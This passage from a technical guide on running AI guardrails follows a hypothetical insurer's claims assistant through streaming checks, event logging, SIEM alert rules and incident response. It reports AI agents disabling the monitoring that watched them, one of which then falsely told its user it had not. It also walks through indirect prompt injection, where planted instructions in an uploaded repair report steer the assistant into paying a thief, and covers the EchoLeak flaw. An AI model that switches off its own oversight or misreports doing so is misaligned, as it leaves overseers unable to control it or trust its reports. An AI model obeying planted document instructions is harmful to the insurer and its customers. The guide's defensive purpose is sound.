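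When a slow check runs alongside an agent, the agent may act before the check finishes. OpenAI's *Guardrails*, part of the manual for its agent framework, describes parallel running as the default and warns that the model may already have run tools by the time a check fails. Suppose the insurer's assistant pays the builder after 5 seconds, and a guard that writes out its reasoning needs 9. The guard may correctly detect an attack, but only 4 seconds after the payment.

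OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends waiting for the check to finish when starting the agent sooner would be too risky or too expensive. The insurer could instead let the model read documents and draft its answer during the check, and hold only the payment until it finishes. This requires a check on the payment tool itself. In OpenAI's framework, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that writes the final answer, so neither would stop a payment by an agent in the middle. Tool checks cover functions the developer has written, but not some built-in tools, such as the one that runs commands on a computer.

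### Checking text as it streams

Chat applications usually show an answer while the model is still writing it. A guardrail can hold back each piece of text until it has been checked, or release it immediately and stop the stream if it later finds a problem.

Suppliers differ on whether text is checked before users see it by default. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes a default mode in Bedrock that holds text back until it has been checked, and an optional "asynchronous" mode that releases it at once. The optional mode can't mask personal data, since the user may already have it. NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* says that NeMo Guardrails sends text to the user before the check runs unless the developer changes a setting. A team that moved from Bedrock to NeMo and kept the defaults would start showing users unchecked text, perhaps without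 noticing.

Holding text back delays the first words:

delay = tokens held back ÷ tokens generated per second + time for one check

NeMo checks 200 tokens at a time by default. If the model writes 50 tokens a second and each check takes 100 ms, holding back 200 tokens would delay the first words by 4.1 seconds. AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* gives a default interval of 50 characters for Bedrock's agents, perhaps 12 tokens, which would cut the delay to about a third of a second. But a 4,000-character answer then needs 80 checks instead of about five, and if they run one after another, each has to finish within 240 ms to keep up with the model.

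Short pieces also lack context. A break could fall after "pipes" in "The policy covers burst pipes, unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days", or in the middle of a card number. NeMo carries 50 tokens over from one piece to the next to reduce this problem. Sharma and colleagues' answer classifier scores the whole answer so far at every token. That gives it many chances to raise a false alarm, which is one reason the later probe averages its scores.

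An accurate classifier doesn't help if the software keeps sending text after an answer is flagged. Because of an error in Sharma and colleagues' set-up, participants could receive up to 128 more tokens, or about 100 words, after the classifier had flagged an answer. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until they found the error. A buyer can test for this by having the assistant write a long answer that includes a harmless phrase the guardrail is set to block, then counting the words that arrive after the phrase.

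### Flagging invented names as the model writes them

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) applied streaming checks to hallucinations. They focused on invented names, dates and citations because a detector can flag these as they appear, but can judge a claim only once the sentence is complete. They used a language model with web search to label names, dates and citations as supported or not, then trained probes to score each token from the activations of the model writing it.

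On long answers from Llama 3.3 70B, a simple probe had an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.71 for semantic entropy, a slower method that generates several answers and measures how much their meanings differ. Training small additions to Llama along with the probe raised the AUROC to 0.90, and this version caught 72% of the invented items at an FPR of 10%. That FPR is per item, so an answer with ten correct names and dates would have a 65% chance of at least one false flag if the errors were independent. The labels were also imperfect. When Obeso and colleagues planted known errors in other texts, the labelling model found 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged items.

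Obeso and colleagues also tried stopping an answer as soon as any token scored too high and replying "I don't know" instead. On a set of hard factual questions, Llama normally attempted about 80% and got fewer than 30% of those right. Stopping early made its remaining answers more accurate, but a worthwhile improvement meant losing about half of the correct answers. The researchers conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough for production.

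A more basic problem for the insurer is that the probe learned to compare answers with facts about the world, not with the supplied policy text. It might flag a made-up court case, but it is not designed to detect an excess given as £250 when the policy says £500. It can also miss errors that connect two real things, such as a policy and an exclusion that belongs to a different policy.

### Checking after delivery

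An asynchronous check can be as slow and thorough as the budget allows. The insurer could have a large LLM judge compare each answer with the whole policy instead of a few retrieved clauses. This works if somebody can still correct the mistake. A claims handler who is warned ten seconds after a wrong answer may still have the customer on the phone, but one who is warned the next morning has to ring the customer back and apologise.

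The insurer could also check a random sample of 500 of its 10,000 daily answers. That would be enough to notice if the share with unsupported statements rose from 9% to 15%, for example after a change of model. But it would catch only about one in twenty of the answers with unsupported statements.

### Payments and other actions that cannot be undone

A payment must be checked before the tool runs, and it can wait for the result. Running the 300 ms check on 10,000 payments a day takes 50 minutes of computing, so the insurer could skip the faster first check and send every payment to the slower one. This would probably catch some of the attacks that the first check misses. It would also raise more false alarms, because a harmless payment would no longer have to fail two checks to be flagged. If the slower check wrongly flagged 2% of all payments, there would be about 200 false alarms a day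 instead of 10. Having a person review the extra 190 at £15 each would cost about £2,850 a day. That is worth paying if it stops two more £2,700 thefts a day, but not if the insurer faces only 20 attacks a year.

Human approval takes even longer, but it need not occupy the system. OpenAI's framework can save a paused run's state and resume from the same point when somebody approves the action. For security-testing agents, OpenAI advises developers to fail closed, refusing the action if the review times out or is unavailable. The insurer already requires this for payments.

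## What should a guardrail event contain, and how does it reach the SIEM?

When the insurer's injection detector stops a builder's repair report, the security team sees only what the guardrail recorded. If the record is poor, they may not be able to find out who planted the text, how far the attack got, or whether the detector was right.

### Why a web log is not enough

A web server's log normally records each request on one line, with the time, the sender's network address, the page requested, a status code and the size of the reply. If a claim document contained an injection, the line might show a handler's computer sending a message to the assistant at 10:42 and getting a normal reply, even if the assistant had just paid a thief. The handler, not the attacker, sent that request, and the hostile text was in a report that the builder had uploaded days earlier. Logging the handler's full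 message would add only a question about a burst pipe.

A guardrail that logs "10:42:07 blocked: prompt injection" is slightly better, because the SOC knows that something happened. But an investigator can't tell from that entry whether the handler or the builder supplied the text, which claim it concerned, or whether a payment had already gone out. If the insurer later changes the threshold, nobody can work out whether the new setting would have blocked the same report.

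Soto, in *Splunking the LLM Gateways. Search Head Meets Prompt Head*, recommends logging the user or agent, application and model behind every request, along with the policy, its version, the decision and any approval or exception. A shared ID should link the model calls, document retrievals and tool calls. Soto writes for Splunk, which has an interest in customers sending it more data, but an investigator would want every item on this list.

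### One complete record

A full record for the repair report could look like this (the values are invented):

| Field | Value | What an investigator can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | evt-7f3a91 | Recognise a second copy of the same event |
| Time | 4 December 2026, 10:42:07.318 UTC | Put events from different systems in order |
| Trace ID | 4bf92f35 | Find everything else that happened during this request, including any payment |
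| Session ID | s-2291 | Find the rest of the conversation |
| User | handler-118 | Ask the handler what happened |
| Agent and its model | claims-assistant 3.2, with the model's name and version | Check whether the fault began with an update |
| Inspection point | Retrieved document | Rule out the handler's own message |
| Source of the text | Repair report, version 2, page 6, uploaded by the builder | Find the builder's other reports |
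| Guardrail and its model | Injection detector 2.1, model of 12 October | Repeat the check |
| Policy | Claim documents, version 14 | See which rules applied that day |
| Score and threshold | 0.94; acts at 0.80 or above | Judge how close the decision was |
| Action | Replaced the report with a notice | See what the assistant received |
| Latency | 14 ms | Spot a guardrail that is slowing down |
| Content | A hash, and a pointer to a stored copy | Read the text, if authorised |

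A hash is a short code that software computes from a text. Changing one character gives a different code, so the hash shows whether the stored copy is still the text that the detector checked. The pointer has to lead to a version of the report that can't change. Otherwise the builder could upload a clean version, and the investigator would open that one.

If the insurer rents its model, the record should also include the provider's request ID. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes alerts that OpenAI can send to customers about their agents, and advises customers to keep the request and response IDs after a blocked task. Without those IDs, the insurer would struggle to match an alert to a claim.

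Real products record less than this by default. Mend's *Observability*, the manual for a guardrail library, describes an event for every check, including checks that allow the text or fail with an error. The event includes the exact text. But its "direction" field is only "input" or "output", which does not distinguish a builder's report from a handler's question. It also has no dedicated field for the score, threshold or policy version. Developers can add these, but only if they know somebody will need them. A buyer should ask to see a sample event before choosing a product.

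### Fitting the record into OCSF

The Open Cybersecurity Schema Framework (OCSF) is an open standard that gives security events common names and codes, so one SIEM search can cover products from many suppliers. According to AWS, version 1.8.0, released on 16 March 2026, added fields for AI models, token counts and message roles. LangWatch's *OCSF / SIEM export*, part of the manual for a monitoring product, describes an export that uses version 1.9.0 and also records the agent in a separate object.

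Two OCSF event classes could suit a guardrail: Detection Finding and API Activity. Tenzir's *Detection Finding* describes the first as a class for alerts from security products. A product that can block things should add the "security control" profile, an optional set of fields that includes the action taken. API Activity covers calls from one piece of software to another. lmodel's *Class*, an online copy of part of the schema, lists the AI fields for API Activity and two other activity classes, but not for Detection Finding.

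The insurer can use both classes, logging an API Activity event for every check and an additional Detection Finding for every flag, linked by the trace ID. At about a thousand flags a day, the extra events cost almost nothing.

Two suppliers can both follow OCSF and still describe the same event differently. OWASP's *AOS tracing with OCSF* puts the agent in the user field, while LangWatch puts the person there. OCSF's API Activity event class has codes for creating, reading, updating and deleting, but none for running a model. LangWatch therefore uses "other", while OWASP's examples use "create", so a search for one code would miss events recorded under the other. Even within OWASP's examples, the session ID is sometimes in a standard field and sometimes in "unmapped", which holds data that has no standard field. The insurer should test its searches on real events from each product it uses.

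### OpenTelemetry's unfinished conventions

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does. It records each request as a trace made up of spans, each covering one step, such as a model call. Its conventions for generative AI set common names for the details recorded. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that the project moved these conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. On 21 August they were still in development and had no official release. An insurer that adopts them now should record which version its software uses, because a saved search will find nothing if a field it relies on is renamed.

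The conventions include an event for evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation. The event suits a groundedness checker well and could also hold an injection score. There is no settled way to record what the guardrail did next. Microsoft already has a guardrail span in its telemetry library and recommends attaching it to the model or tool call that the guardrail protects. One call can have several spans, which is useful when a payment goes through several checks.

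The record maps onto the two standards roughly as follows:

| Part of the record | OCSF | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Event ID | `metadata.uid` | Span ID |
| Time | `time` | Start of the span |
| Trace | `metadata.correlation_uid` or `trace.uid` | Trace ID |
| Session | `message_context.uid` or `actor.session.uid` | `gen_ai.conversation.id` |
| User | `actor.user` | `user.id` |
| Agent | `ai_agent` | `gen_ai.agent.id` |
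| The agent's model | `ai_model` | `gen_ai.response.model` |
| Inspection point | Custom field | Partly clear from the span that the check belongs to |
| Source of the text | Message role only | Custom field |
| Guardrail and version | `metadata.product` | Not settled |
| Policy | `policy`, in the security control profile | Not settled |
| Score | `confidence_score`, a whole number | `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value` |
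| Threshold | Custom field | Not settled |
| Action | `action_id` | Not settled |
| Latency | `duration` | Length of the span |
| Hash and pointer | `evidences`, in a Detection Finding | Custom field |

The most serious gap is the source of the text, which an investigator of an indirect injection needs first. lmodel's *Enum* lists the roles that OCSF allows for a message. The closest is "retriever", which shows that the application fetched the text but not that a builder wrote it. The action can also be hard to record. Query's *Detection Finding* explains that it is "Allowed" or "Denied" in most cases, and neither word describes replacing a report with a notice. The detector's own model needs a custom field, because `ai_model` already holds the assistant's model.

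Custom fields are searchable, but every supplier names them differently. Microsoft has a separate table for agent events in Sentinel, its SIEM, so a company that uses Sentinel may need a third set of names. The insurer should choose its own names for the missing fields and convert each product's events to those names before the events reach the SIEM.

### Four routes to the SIEM

If the insurer's server sends an event and gets no acknowledgement, the event may never have arrived, or the SIEM may have stored it and only the acknowledgement was lost. Resending the event may create a duplicate, but that is better for security records than risking a gap, provided every event has a fixed ID that lets the SIEM recognise the second copy.

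| Route | Usual delay | How events go missing | How duplicates arise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct push: the guardrail's software sends events to the SIEM | Seconds | The SIEM is down for longer than the sender keeps trying | An acknowledgement goes missing |
| Message queue: a separate service holds events until the SIEM collects them | Seconds | Events expire before the SIEM reads them | The reader crashes after storing an event but before removing it from the queue |
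| File or cloud log: the software writes files that the SIEM reads later | Minutes | Somebody deletes a file too early | The reader restarts and reads a file again |
| Periodic pull: the SIEM asks for new events at intervals | Up to the interval, or longer | An event appears late, after the reader has passed its place | The reader loses its place, or an old record changes |

Cisco's *Ship events to Splunk* describes how DefenseClaw, a security tool for AI agents, pushes events directly to Splunk. Set-up fails if the address or password is wrong, so a typing error can't go unnoticed and leave the SIEM empty. A dashboard shows how far delivery has fallen behind, and ready-made alerts report a growing backlog or a guardrail that has gone offline. Cisco's instructions give no figure for how many events DefenseClaw can hold while Splunk is down, but a buyer could test this by disconnecting Splunk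 for an hour and counting the events that arrive afterwards.

LangWatch offers both push and pull, but it can push only one of its three kinds of event, and the customer has to pull the other two. It pushes events in batches of up to 100 by default, signs them so that the receiver can check where they came from, and retries after a failure. It warns that retrying can deliver an event twice. LangWatch sends OCSF events only to receivers that subscribe to them by name, so a customer could easily subscribe to all events with an asterisk and not notice that no OCSF events arrive.

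LangWatch holds each entry in its record of administrators' actions for ten minutes before customers can pull it, so that they don't miss entries written late. An insurer that pulls every five minutes would therefore receive some entries about 15 minutes after the event. If a trace changes after export, LangWatch exports it again under the same ID, and the SIEM should keep the newer copy.

Cloud logging often combines files with a queue. Elastic's *Amazon Security Lake* describes two ways to read AWS's store of security logs, either listing the stored files at intervals or using a queue that receives a notification for each new file. LangWatch reads the same store through a queue and deletes each message only after writing the events, so a crash causes duplicate events rather than missing ones.

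The insurer could reasonably push its flags, because somebody may need to act on them within minutes, and write everything else to files.

### Keeping delivery away from the user's request

The guardrail should write each event to a buffer on its own server and carry on while a separate process delivers it to the SIEM, so that logging doesn't delay the claims handler. If every check had to wait 50 ms for the SIEM's acknowledgement, a request with five checks would take an extra 250 ms, and the assistant would stop working whenever the SIEM was down.

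Mend's library sends each event to several destinations at once, and a failure at one does not affect the others. But the library waits for some delivery functions and calls the others directly, so a slow database might still delay the request. A developer can test this by adding a destination that takes five seconds and timing the assistant.

The buffer has to be large enough to hold events during a SIEM outage. A million requests a day with five checks each produce about 58 events a second. At 2 kilobytes per event, an hour-long outage would leave about 208,000 events in the buffer, or 420 megabytes. That fits easily on a disk, while events held only in memory would be lost if the server restarted. For payments, the insurer can also refuse to pay until the event is written to disk, and the write usually takes a few milliseconds.

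### Whether to store the text

An investigator usually needs the words that triggered the detector. But a claim file can contain medical histories, addresses and bank details, and dozens of people may be able to search the SIEM. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI events* lets software record prompts and answers only if the application has turned this on, partly because of privacy and data size. LangWatch never exports prompts or answers, whereas Soto demonstrates Splunk searches that display both in full.

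Storing only a hash protects privacy better, but the hashes of two attacks that differ by one word won't match. A plain hash of a short text is also easy to reverse. For example, anyone can hash every possible eight-digit account number and look for a match. A keyed hash, which is computed from the text and a secret key, prevents this unless the key leaks.

Redaction can remove evidence. If a filter replaces every account number with "[ACCOUNT]", an investigator can't see that five builders' reports asked for payment into the same account. Replacing each number with a keyed hash hides the number but still lets the investigator see that the accounts match.

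It is probably best for the insurer to send the SIEM everything except the text, and to keep the flagged passage in a separate store that only a few investigators can open. That store needs its own log of who read what, and a date for deleting the text. The insurer also has to check the other fields, because a file name such as "Mrs Patel hip operation.pdf" reveals a medical detail even when the prompt is removed. Wang describes a TrueFoundry setting that strips prompts and answers from exported traces, but warns that any custom fields still need a review.

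### The cost of logging allowed requests

Cisco estimates 50 to 200 megabytes of data a day for every 1,000 model calls, which is 50 to 200 gigabytes at a million calls a day. At an invented SIEM price of £4 a gigabyte, the insurer would pay between £73,000 and £292,000 a year. With 2-kilobyte records and five checks per request, it would send 10 gigabytes a day and pay about £15,000 a year. Most of the difference probably comes from how much each event contains, so leaving out the text saves money as well as protecting privacy.

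Recording only the flags would be far cheaper still, but the insurer would have no record of an attack that the detector missed and couldn't tell a quiet day from a broken guardrail. Cisco tells users to watch whether the number of verdicts follows the traffic, because a large dip means the software is down. Keeping a random 1% of allowed requests would still show such a dip but lose the record of any particular theft 99 times in 100.

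A sensible compromise is to send the SIEM a full record of every flag and every payment, plus a per-minute count of allowed checks. About 1,100 flags and 10,000 payments a day produce only about 22 megabytes of full records. The remaining records can go into ordinary cloud storage, which is much cheaper but slower to search. Cisco recommends keeping events for at least 90 days, but the AI Act requires six months for high-risk systems.

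### When an AI tool reads the logs

Security teams increasingly use language models to summarise alerts. Tenzir describes a step in its data pipeline that sends each event to a model and attaches the reply. If the event includes the builder's hostile text, the insurer passes the injection to a second model, which helps decide what the security team looks at. At worst, the summary might describe the attack as a harmless test. If the model can also close alerts, the security team may never read the original event.

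Leaving the text out of the event removes most of this risk, though some can remain in other fields. An attacker may choose a document's file name, and an LLM judge's explanation may quote the attack. OWASP's format also has a field for the agent's reasoning, which a successful injection could influence. Tenzir advises keeping the data sent to the summarising model small and explicit. The insurer could limit that data to times, scores and codes from fixed lists, and show any free text only to people. The model should not be able to close an alert or change a rule.

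### Logs that an agent can alter

In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its AI agents weakened the systems monitoring them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), one agent turned off alerts to the security team while repairing software. Another removed a monitor while moving a program, then falsely told the user it had not. Both treated routine instructions as permission to do so. OpenAI thinks this could be "benign" over-persistence but has no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

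The agents' ability to do this matters more to the insurer than their reasons. Its claims assistant can't edit code, but a coding agent that maintains the assistant might be able to remove the line that records events. Configuration files can be a weak point too. DefenseClaw stores its Splunk password in a file that only one user account can read and change, but an agent running under that account has the same access.

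The software that records events should therefore run under a separate account, or on a gateway that the agent cannot change. Its password for the log store should allow it to add records but not to edit or delete them. Numbering the events exposes gaps, and chaining them makes edits visible:

hash of this record = H(hash of the previous record, contents of this record)

Here H is the hash function. Changing one old record changes its hash and breaks every later link. Someone who can rewrite the whole log could recompute the chain, so the insurer should copy the latest hash to a separate system every few minutes.

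A chain can't reveal an event that nobody recorded, and an agent's assurance that monitoring is still on is poor evidence. A better check is to compare the guardrail's log with a record that neither the assistant nor a coding agent can edit, such as the bank statement. If the statement shows 10,000 payments and the log shows 9,988 payment checks, then 12 payments went out with no check or no record of one.

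## How do analysts turn guardrail events into alerts and responses?

At five minutes each, the 1,000 daily false alarms from the insurer's stricter injection detector would take about 83 hours to review, a full day's work for more than ten people. The analysts would also find about 65 real attacks, but the detector had already flagged these and could have blocked them automatically. A single verdict should therefore rarely trigger a page. It should go into the SIEM, where software can look for combinations of events that harmless traffic seldom produces.

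### Three rules that combine events

The simplest combination is several blocked prompts from one account:

```
every hour, for each account:
    n = number of different prompts that a guardrail blocked in that hour
    if n is 2 or more:
        open a case containing all n prompts
```

Suppose 2,000 staff send the insurer's million daily requests, spread evenly over eight hours, and the detector wrongly blocks 0.1% of them at random. An attacker makes five attempts in an hour, and the detector catches each with a probability of 65%. The effect of the limit is then:

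| Blocked prompts needed | False cases a day | Analysts' time | Chance of noticing the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 970 | 81 hours | 99% |
| 2 | 30 | 2.5 hours | 95% |
| 3 | 0.6 | 3 minutes | 76% |

Two violations looks like the best alert threshold here. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Violations by a Single User* (2024), a ready-made search for Amazon's service, also opens an alert at two. It lists misunderstandings and overly strict policies as innocent explanations for the violations.

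Real false alarms aren't random, though. A handler on the cyber-insurance team might paste in phishing emails all day and trigger the rule every hour. Comparing the blocked prompts helps analysts distinguish this from an attack, because an attacker tends to reword one request rather than paste in many unrelated emails.

A second rule looks for signs that an injection worked:

```
when a detector flags document D:
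    for each session S that read D:
        look at the hour after S read D
        if S called a tool in an unusual way
           or connected to an unapproved address:
            hold any payment that has not gone out
            open a high-severity case
```

For the insurer, an unusual tool call could be a payment on a claim that the handler hasn't opened. If 300 of the daily false alarms concern documents, and one harmless session in 100 contains an unusual payment or connection, both will occur in the same session by chance about three times a day. Soto describes Splunk searches that put the user, prompt, tool and later action on one timeline, and Cisco supplies a saved search for unexpected outbound connections.

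The hour starts when the assistant reads the document, because the flag may arrive later. Microsoft's *Alerts for AI services* warns that alerts from different sources take different amounts of time to appear. If the guardrail replaced the document with a notice, no unusual action should follow. If one does, the assistant may have received the document's text some other way.

The third rule looks for missing events:

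```
every five minutes, for each guardrail:
    expected = number of items that the gateway sent for checking
    actual = number of verdicts that reached the SIEM
    if actual is below 90% of expected twice in a row:
        page the engineer on call
```

The insurer averages about 3,500 requests every five minutes, and five guardrails check each one, producing 17,500 verdicts. If one guardrail stops, the total falls by only 20%, which could be mistaken for a normal dip in traffic. A separate count for that guardrail would fall from 3,500 to zero. The expected number of verdicts has to come from the gateway's own count of traffic, because a count kept by the guardrail would stop when the guardrail did.

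This rule should page somebody even without any sign of an attack. It misses requests that don't go through the gateway, so the insurer also needs a search like Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Invocations without Guardrails Detected by a Single User* (2024), which looks for several model calls within a minute that had no guardrail attached. People testing a new model can trigger this search innocently.

### How serious is a case?

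In describing its defences against indirect injection, Microsoft (2025) counts an injection as a vulnerability only when it has a security impact, such as leaked data or an action the user didn't intend. The same planted sentence can therefore be much more serious in one system than in another. Its severity depends mostly on where the guardrail found the text, what the assistant is allowed to do, and whether the injection had any effect.

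| What happened | What the assistant can do | Result | Severity | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A guardrail flags one prompt from a handler | Read policies | Blocked | None | Keep the record |
| It flags a builder's report | Read policies and claim files | Replaced with a notice | Low | Claims staff read the report before using it |
| It flags two different prompts from one handler within an hour | Propose payments | Blocked | Medium | An analyst looks the same day |
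| It flags a builder's report, and an unusual payment follows | Propose payments | Payment held | High | An analyst looks within the hour |
| The same | Propose payments | Payment sent | Critical | Page someone immediately |
| Verdicts stop arriving | Propose payments | Payments stop too | High | Page an engineer |

Where the text appears suggests who the attacker is. If it is in a handler's prompt, the insurer knows whose account sent it and can ask that person about it. Text in a document suggests that the handler is probably a victim and that someone outside the company has found a way to reach the assistant.

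Vendors' preset severity ratings only partly follow this logic. Elastic rates repeated violations by one user as medium, but its *AWS Bedrock Guardrails Detected Multiple Policy Violations Within a Single Blocked Request* (2024) rates several violations in one blocked request as low. Microsoft Defender, a security platform with alerts for AI applications, rates a jailbreak attempt as medium whether or not the guardrail blocked it, so the insurer would have to raise or lower that rating itself.

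### Matching cases to ATLAS and to Defender's alerts

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of the ways people attack AI systems. Each technique has a code. MITRE's *LLM Prompt Injection* is AML.T0051, with sub-entries called *Direct* and *Indirect*. MITRE's *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application* covers the earlier step of getting the text into the organisation, for example through email or a shared document. The insurer's cases match the catalogue and Defender's alerts roughly as follows:

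| Case | ATLAS | Nearest Defender alert | Defender's severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A handler tries to talk the assistant out of its payment rules | Direct injection (AML.T0051.000) | Jailbreak attempt | Medium |
| A builder uploads a report with planted instructions | Prompt infiltration (AML.T0093), then indirect injection (AML.T0051.001) | Injection hidden in invisible text | High |
| The assistant proposes an unusual payment | AI agent tool invocation | Anomalous tool invocation | Low |
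| An answer contains a password | Exfiltration, if an attacker receives it | Credential theft attempt | Medium |
| A guardrail stops sending verdicts | None, unless an attacker caused it | None | – |

Defender also has alerts for phishing links in prompts and answers, connections from suspicious addresses, and floods of requests meant to run up a customer's bill. In February 2026, many of the alerts designed for agents were still previews, and the list had no alert specifically for instructions planted in ordinary, visible text, which a doctored repair report may well contain. Microsoft's detector, Prompt Shields, does check for such instructions, and its alerts can appear in Defender, so a buyer should plant a harmless example and see which alert arrives, if any.

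The low rating for an anomalous tool call is reasonable when the alert occurs alone, because software updates and new kinds of work also produce odd calls. The same alert is much more serious when it follows a flagged document. An insurer that hides all low-rated alerts would lose one of the two events its second rule depends on.

ATLAS codes let a security team count similar attacks across products, but the counts are accurate only if alerts are labelled correctly. Elastic labels its repeated-violations search with the codes for both injection and jailbreak, although the search counts any violation of the customer's guardrail policies. Two honest requests that break a rule about personal data could therefore be counted as an attack. Defender labels its alerts with broader categories, such as "Privilege Escalation", so the insurer would have to add the ATLAS codes itself.

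### Investigating a case

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) published a playbook for investigating incidents in its AI products. The analyst first establishes who used the system, when, and which service was involved, then finds out what the system read and which data it may have exposed. After that, the analyst weighs the detector's alert against the rest of the activity. This order is slower than starting with the alert, but it makes the analyst less likely to look for evidence that the detector was right.

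TechInformed, a trade publication, reports that the playbook treats a jailbreak flag as a possible signal, not a confirmed attack. Under the playbook, more than 50 uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistant by one person in an hour are also worth checking, but a heavy user or an automated process can produce that many. Some agents don't require users to sign in, so the analyst may never learn who was responsible.

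The audit logs do not store the full prompts and answers, so an investigator has to get them from a separate tool. Microsoft lets customers include suspicious passages in Defender's alerts, which makes triage faster but shows the text to everyone who can open the alert.

### Responding to a confirmed indirect injection

Suppose an analyst confirms that a builder's report made the assistant pay a bill that nobody had approved. Somebody should ring the bank at once, because it may still be able to stop the payment. Meanwhile the security team can work through these steps:

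1. Suspend the assistant's permission to propose payments. The change belongs in the payment tool or the identity system, since a new instruction to the model is exactly what an injection can override. Handlers can make payments by hand and still use the assistant to search policies.
2. Isolate the report so that no assistant can retrieve it. Copies may remain in the search index, in saved summaries or in an assistant's memory of earlier conversations. MITRE warns that planted prompts can persist for a long time and affect several users and AI tools.
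3. Find every other session that read the report, using its document ID and hash, and check what each session did next. End any that are still open, because an injection can affect the rest of a session. Then search for other files from the same builder.
4. Revoke any password, key or access token that the assistant used or displayed in those sessions. According to TechInformed, Microsoft's playbook says exposed credentials need attention even if nobody seems to have used them. It also has a search that links a credential alert to attempts to list access keys within an hour.
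5. Preserve the evidence, including the original report, the session records, the guardrail's version and threshold, and the payment record. This should start alongside the first step, before anybody changes a setting. It also means pausing any automatic deletion of stored prompts.
6. Report the incident to the people who run the claims department, the legal team and the affected customers. If personal data leaked, UK data protection law normally gives the insurer 72 hours to tell the regulator, unless the leak is unlikely to put anyone at risk. The guardrail's supplier should hear about it too.

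In a separate post on prompt abuse, Microsoft (2026) also recommends using the identity system to block access quickly, and matching AI activity with outside web addresses and files.

The insurer can restore the payment permission once ordinary code blocks this kind of payment. Lowering the detector's threshold until it catches this report isn't enough, because the builder can reword the report.

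### EchoLeak: a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office documents and email. According to Microsoft's description in the GCVE (2025) vulnerability record, an outsider could use command injection to obtain information over a network. The attacker needed no account, and the victim didn't have to do anything.

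Microsoft scored the Copilot flaw 9.3 out of 10 (critical), while NIST scored it 7.5 (high). Both thought it was easy to exploit and could expose a lot of data. They disagreed about whether the damage could spread beyond Copilot and whether an attacker could also alter data. Two experienced organisations can disagree this much about one flaw, so an analyst's first severity rating should be easy to change.

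exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of Microsoft's advisory, lists the flaw as fully mitigated and not exploited. Customers had nothing to install, because Microsoft runs the service. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, also recorded no exploitation, three days after the disclosure. A customer that wanted to check its own data would have had to rely on its logs.

Microsoft now describes an audit record that lists each file, email or other item that Copilot read for an answer. Each item can have a flag for a detected injection, and each prompt can have one for a jailbreak. With records like these, an attack of this kind could have shown up as:

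- an item from an outside sender that had little to do with the user's question
- an injection flag on that item
- confidential files that Copilot read for the same answer
- a connection to an unfamiliar outside address soon afterwards, which would appear in the network's logs and not in Copilot's

The jailbreak flag probably wouldn't have helped, because the user's own prompt was harmless. It is unclear whether the injection flag existed in June 2025 or would have detected this attack. The other three signals are more useful because they don't depend on the detector recognising the text. Each is weak evidence alone, since Copilot routinely reads outside emails and confidential files, so a search would have to look for at least two of them together.

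Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) describes another Copilot flaw that could expose information, so a search like this is worth keeping.

### Who should deal with unsupported answers?

The insurer's hypothetical groundedness checker would flag about 1,650 answers a day. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take the security team another 138 hours a day, and almost none would involve an attacker. The usual causes are a bad search result, an outdated policy or a model that guesses, which the people who run the assistant or maintain the policy texts can fix. These flags should go to a product or quality team.

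Elastic's search for repeated violations doesn't distinguish between types of violation, so it may also count failed groundedness checks and bring them to the security team by accident. A handler who received two badly supported answers could then appear as a suspect. The insurer should filter the search by type of check before using it.

Unlike a single failure, a cluster of failures can point to a shared cause. The checker flags 16.5% of answers overall, so if 50 answers in a day used the same document, about eight flags would be normal, but 40 would need an explanation. The product team can look at the document first, since a badly scanned page could cause the failures. If somebody outside the insurer recently changed the document, or it contains instructions to the assistant, the security team should handle the case.

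A poisoned source can also produce no groundedness failures, because the checker treats its sources as correct. If someone changed the excess in a policy text, the insurer would notice only by comparing answers with its own customer records, or when handlers complained. Complaints about slanted or incomplete summaries deserve attention for the same reason. Microsoft's post on prompt abuse treats such summaries as a possible sign of injection and stresses that the user may have done nothing unsafe.

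### Turning analysts' verdicts into data

When an analyst closes a case, the decision can be used to label the text that triggered it as an attack, harmless, an authorised test or unclear. Analysts need the "unclear" option because tired ones will otherwise choose "harmless" when they aren't sure. The label should also record the reason, because an engineer can work out what to fix from "builder's standard payment terms" but not from "false positive".

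Cases are a biased sample because the rules select the most suspicious events. The insurer could also have analysts label 50 randomly chosen flags a day, which would take about four hours. After 20 working days it would have 1,000 labels, enough to show whether precision is still near 6% or has fallen because of a new kind of invoice. Cisco advises users to watch for a lasting shift towards high-severity verdicts, which can mean either a new threat or a bad rule, and the labels would show which.

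Analysts can't use labels on flagged items to learn about the attacks the detector missed. The detector misses 35 of the insurer's 100 daily attacks, and a random sample of 1,000 unflagged requests would have only about a 3% chance of containing one of them. Sampling the requests just below the threshold may not help much, because Biswas found that missed attacks tend to score close to zero. The insurer will learn more by tracing stolen payments back to the text that caused them, and by sending test attacks through the live system without telling the analysts.

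Analysts can also use the labelled examples to retrain the detector, though this will probably help less than they hope. Shire and Kim's extra harmless examples helped only with similar prompts, so adding builders' invoices to the training data may not reduce false alarms on medical reports.

Analysts may prefer to silence a noisy rule for one team or one builder. That saves time immediately, but the rule will no longer alert them to misuse by anyone who can use that team's accounts or that builder's name. Each exception should have an owner and an expiry date, and none should apply to payments.

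## How should candidate guardrails be tested before one is chosen?

An insurer that already runs a guardrail can learn from its analysts' labels. One that is still choosing has only the vendors' figures and whatever it measures itself. The vendors' figures are good enough for a shortlist of three or four products, which the insurer should then test in this order:

1. Decide where the checks will run, and set limits that every product must meet.
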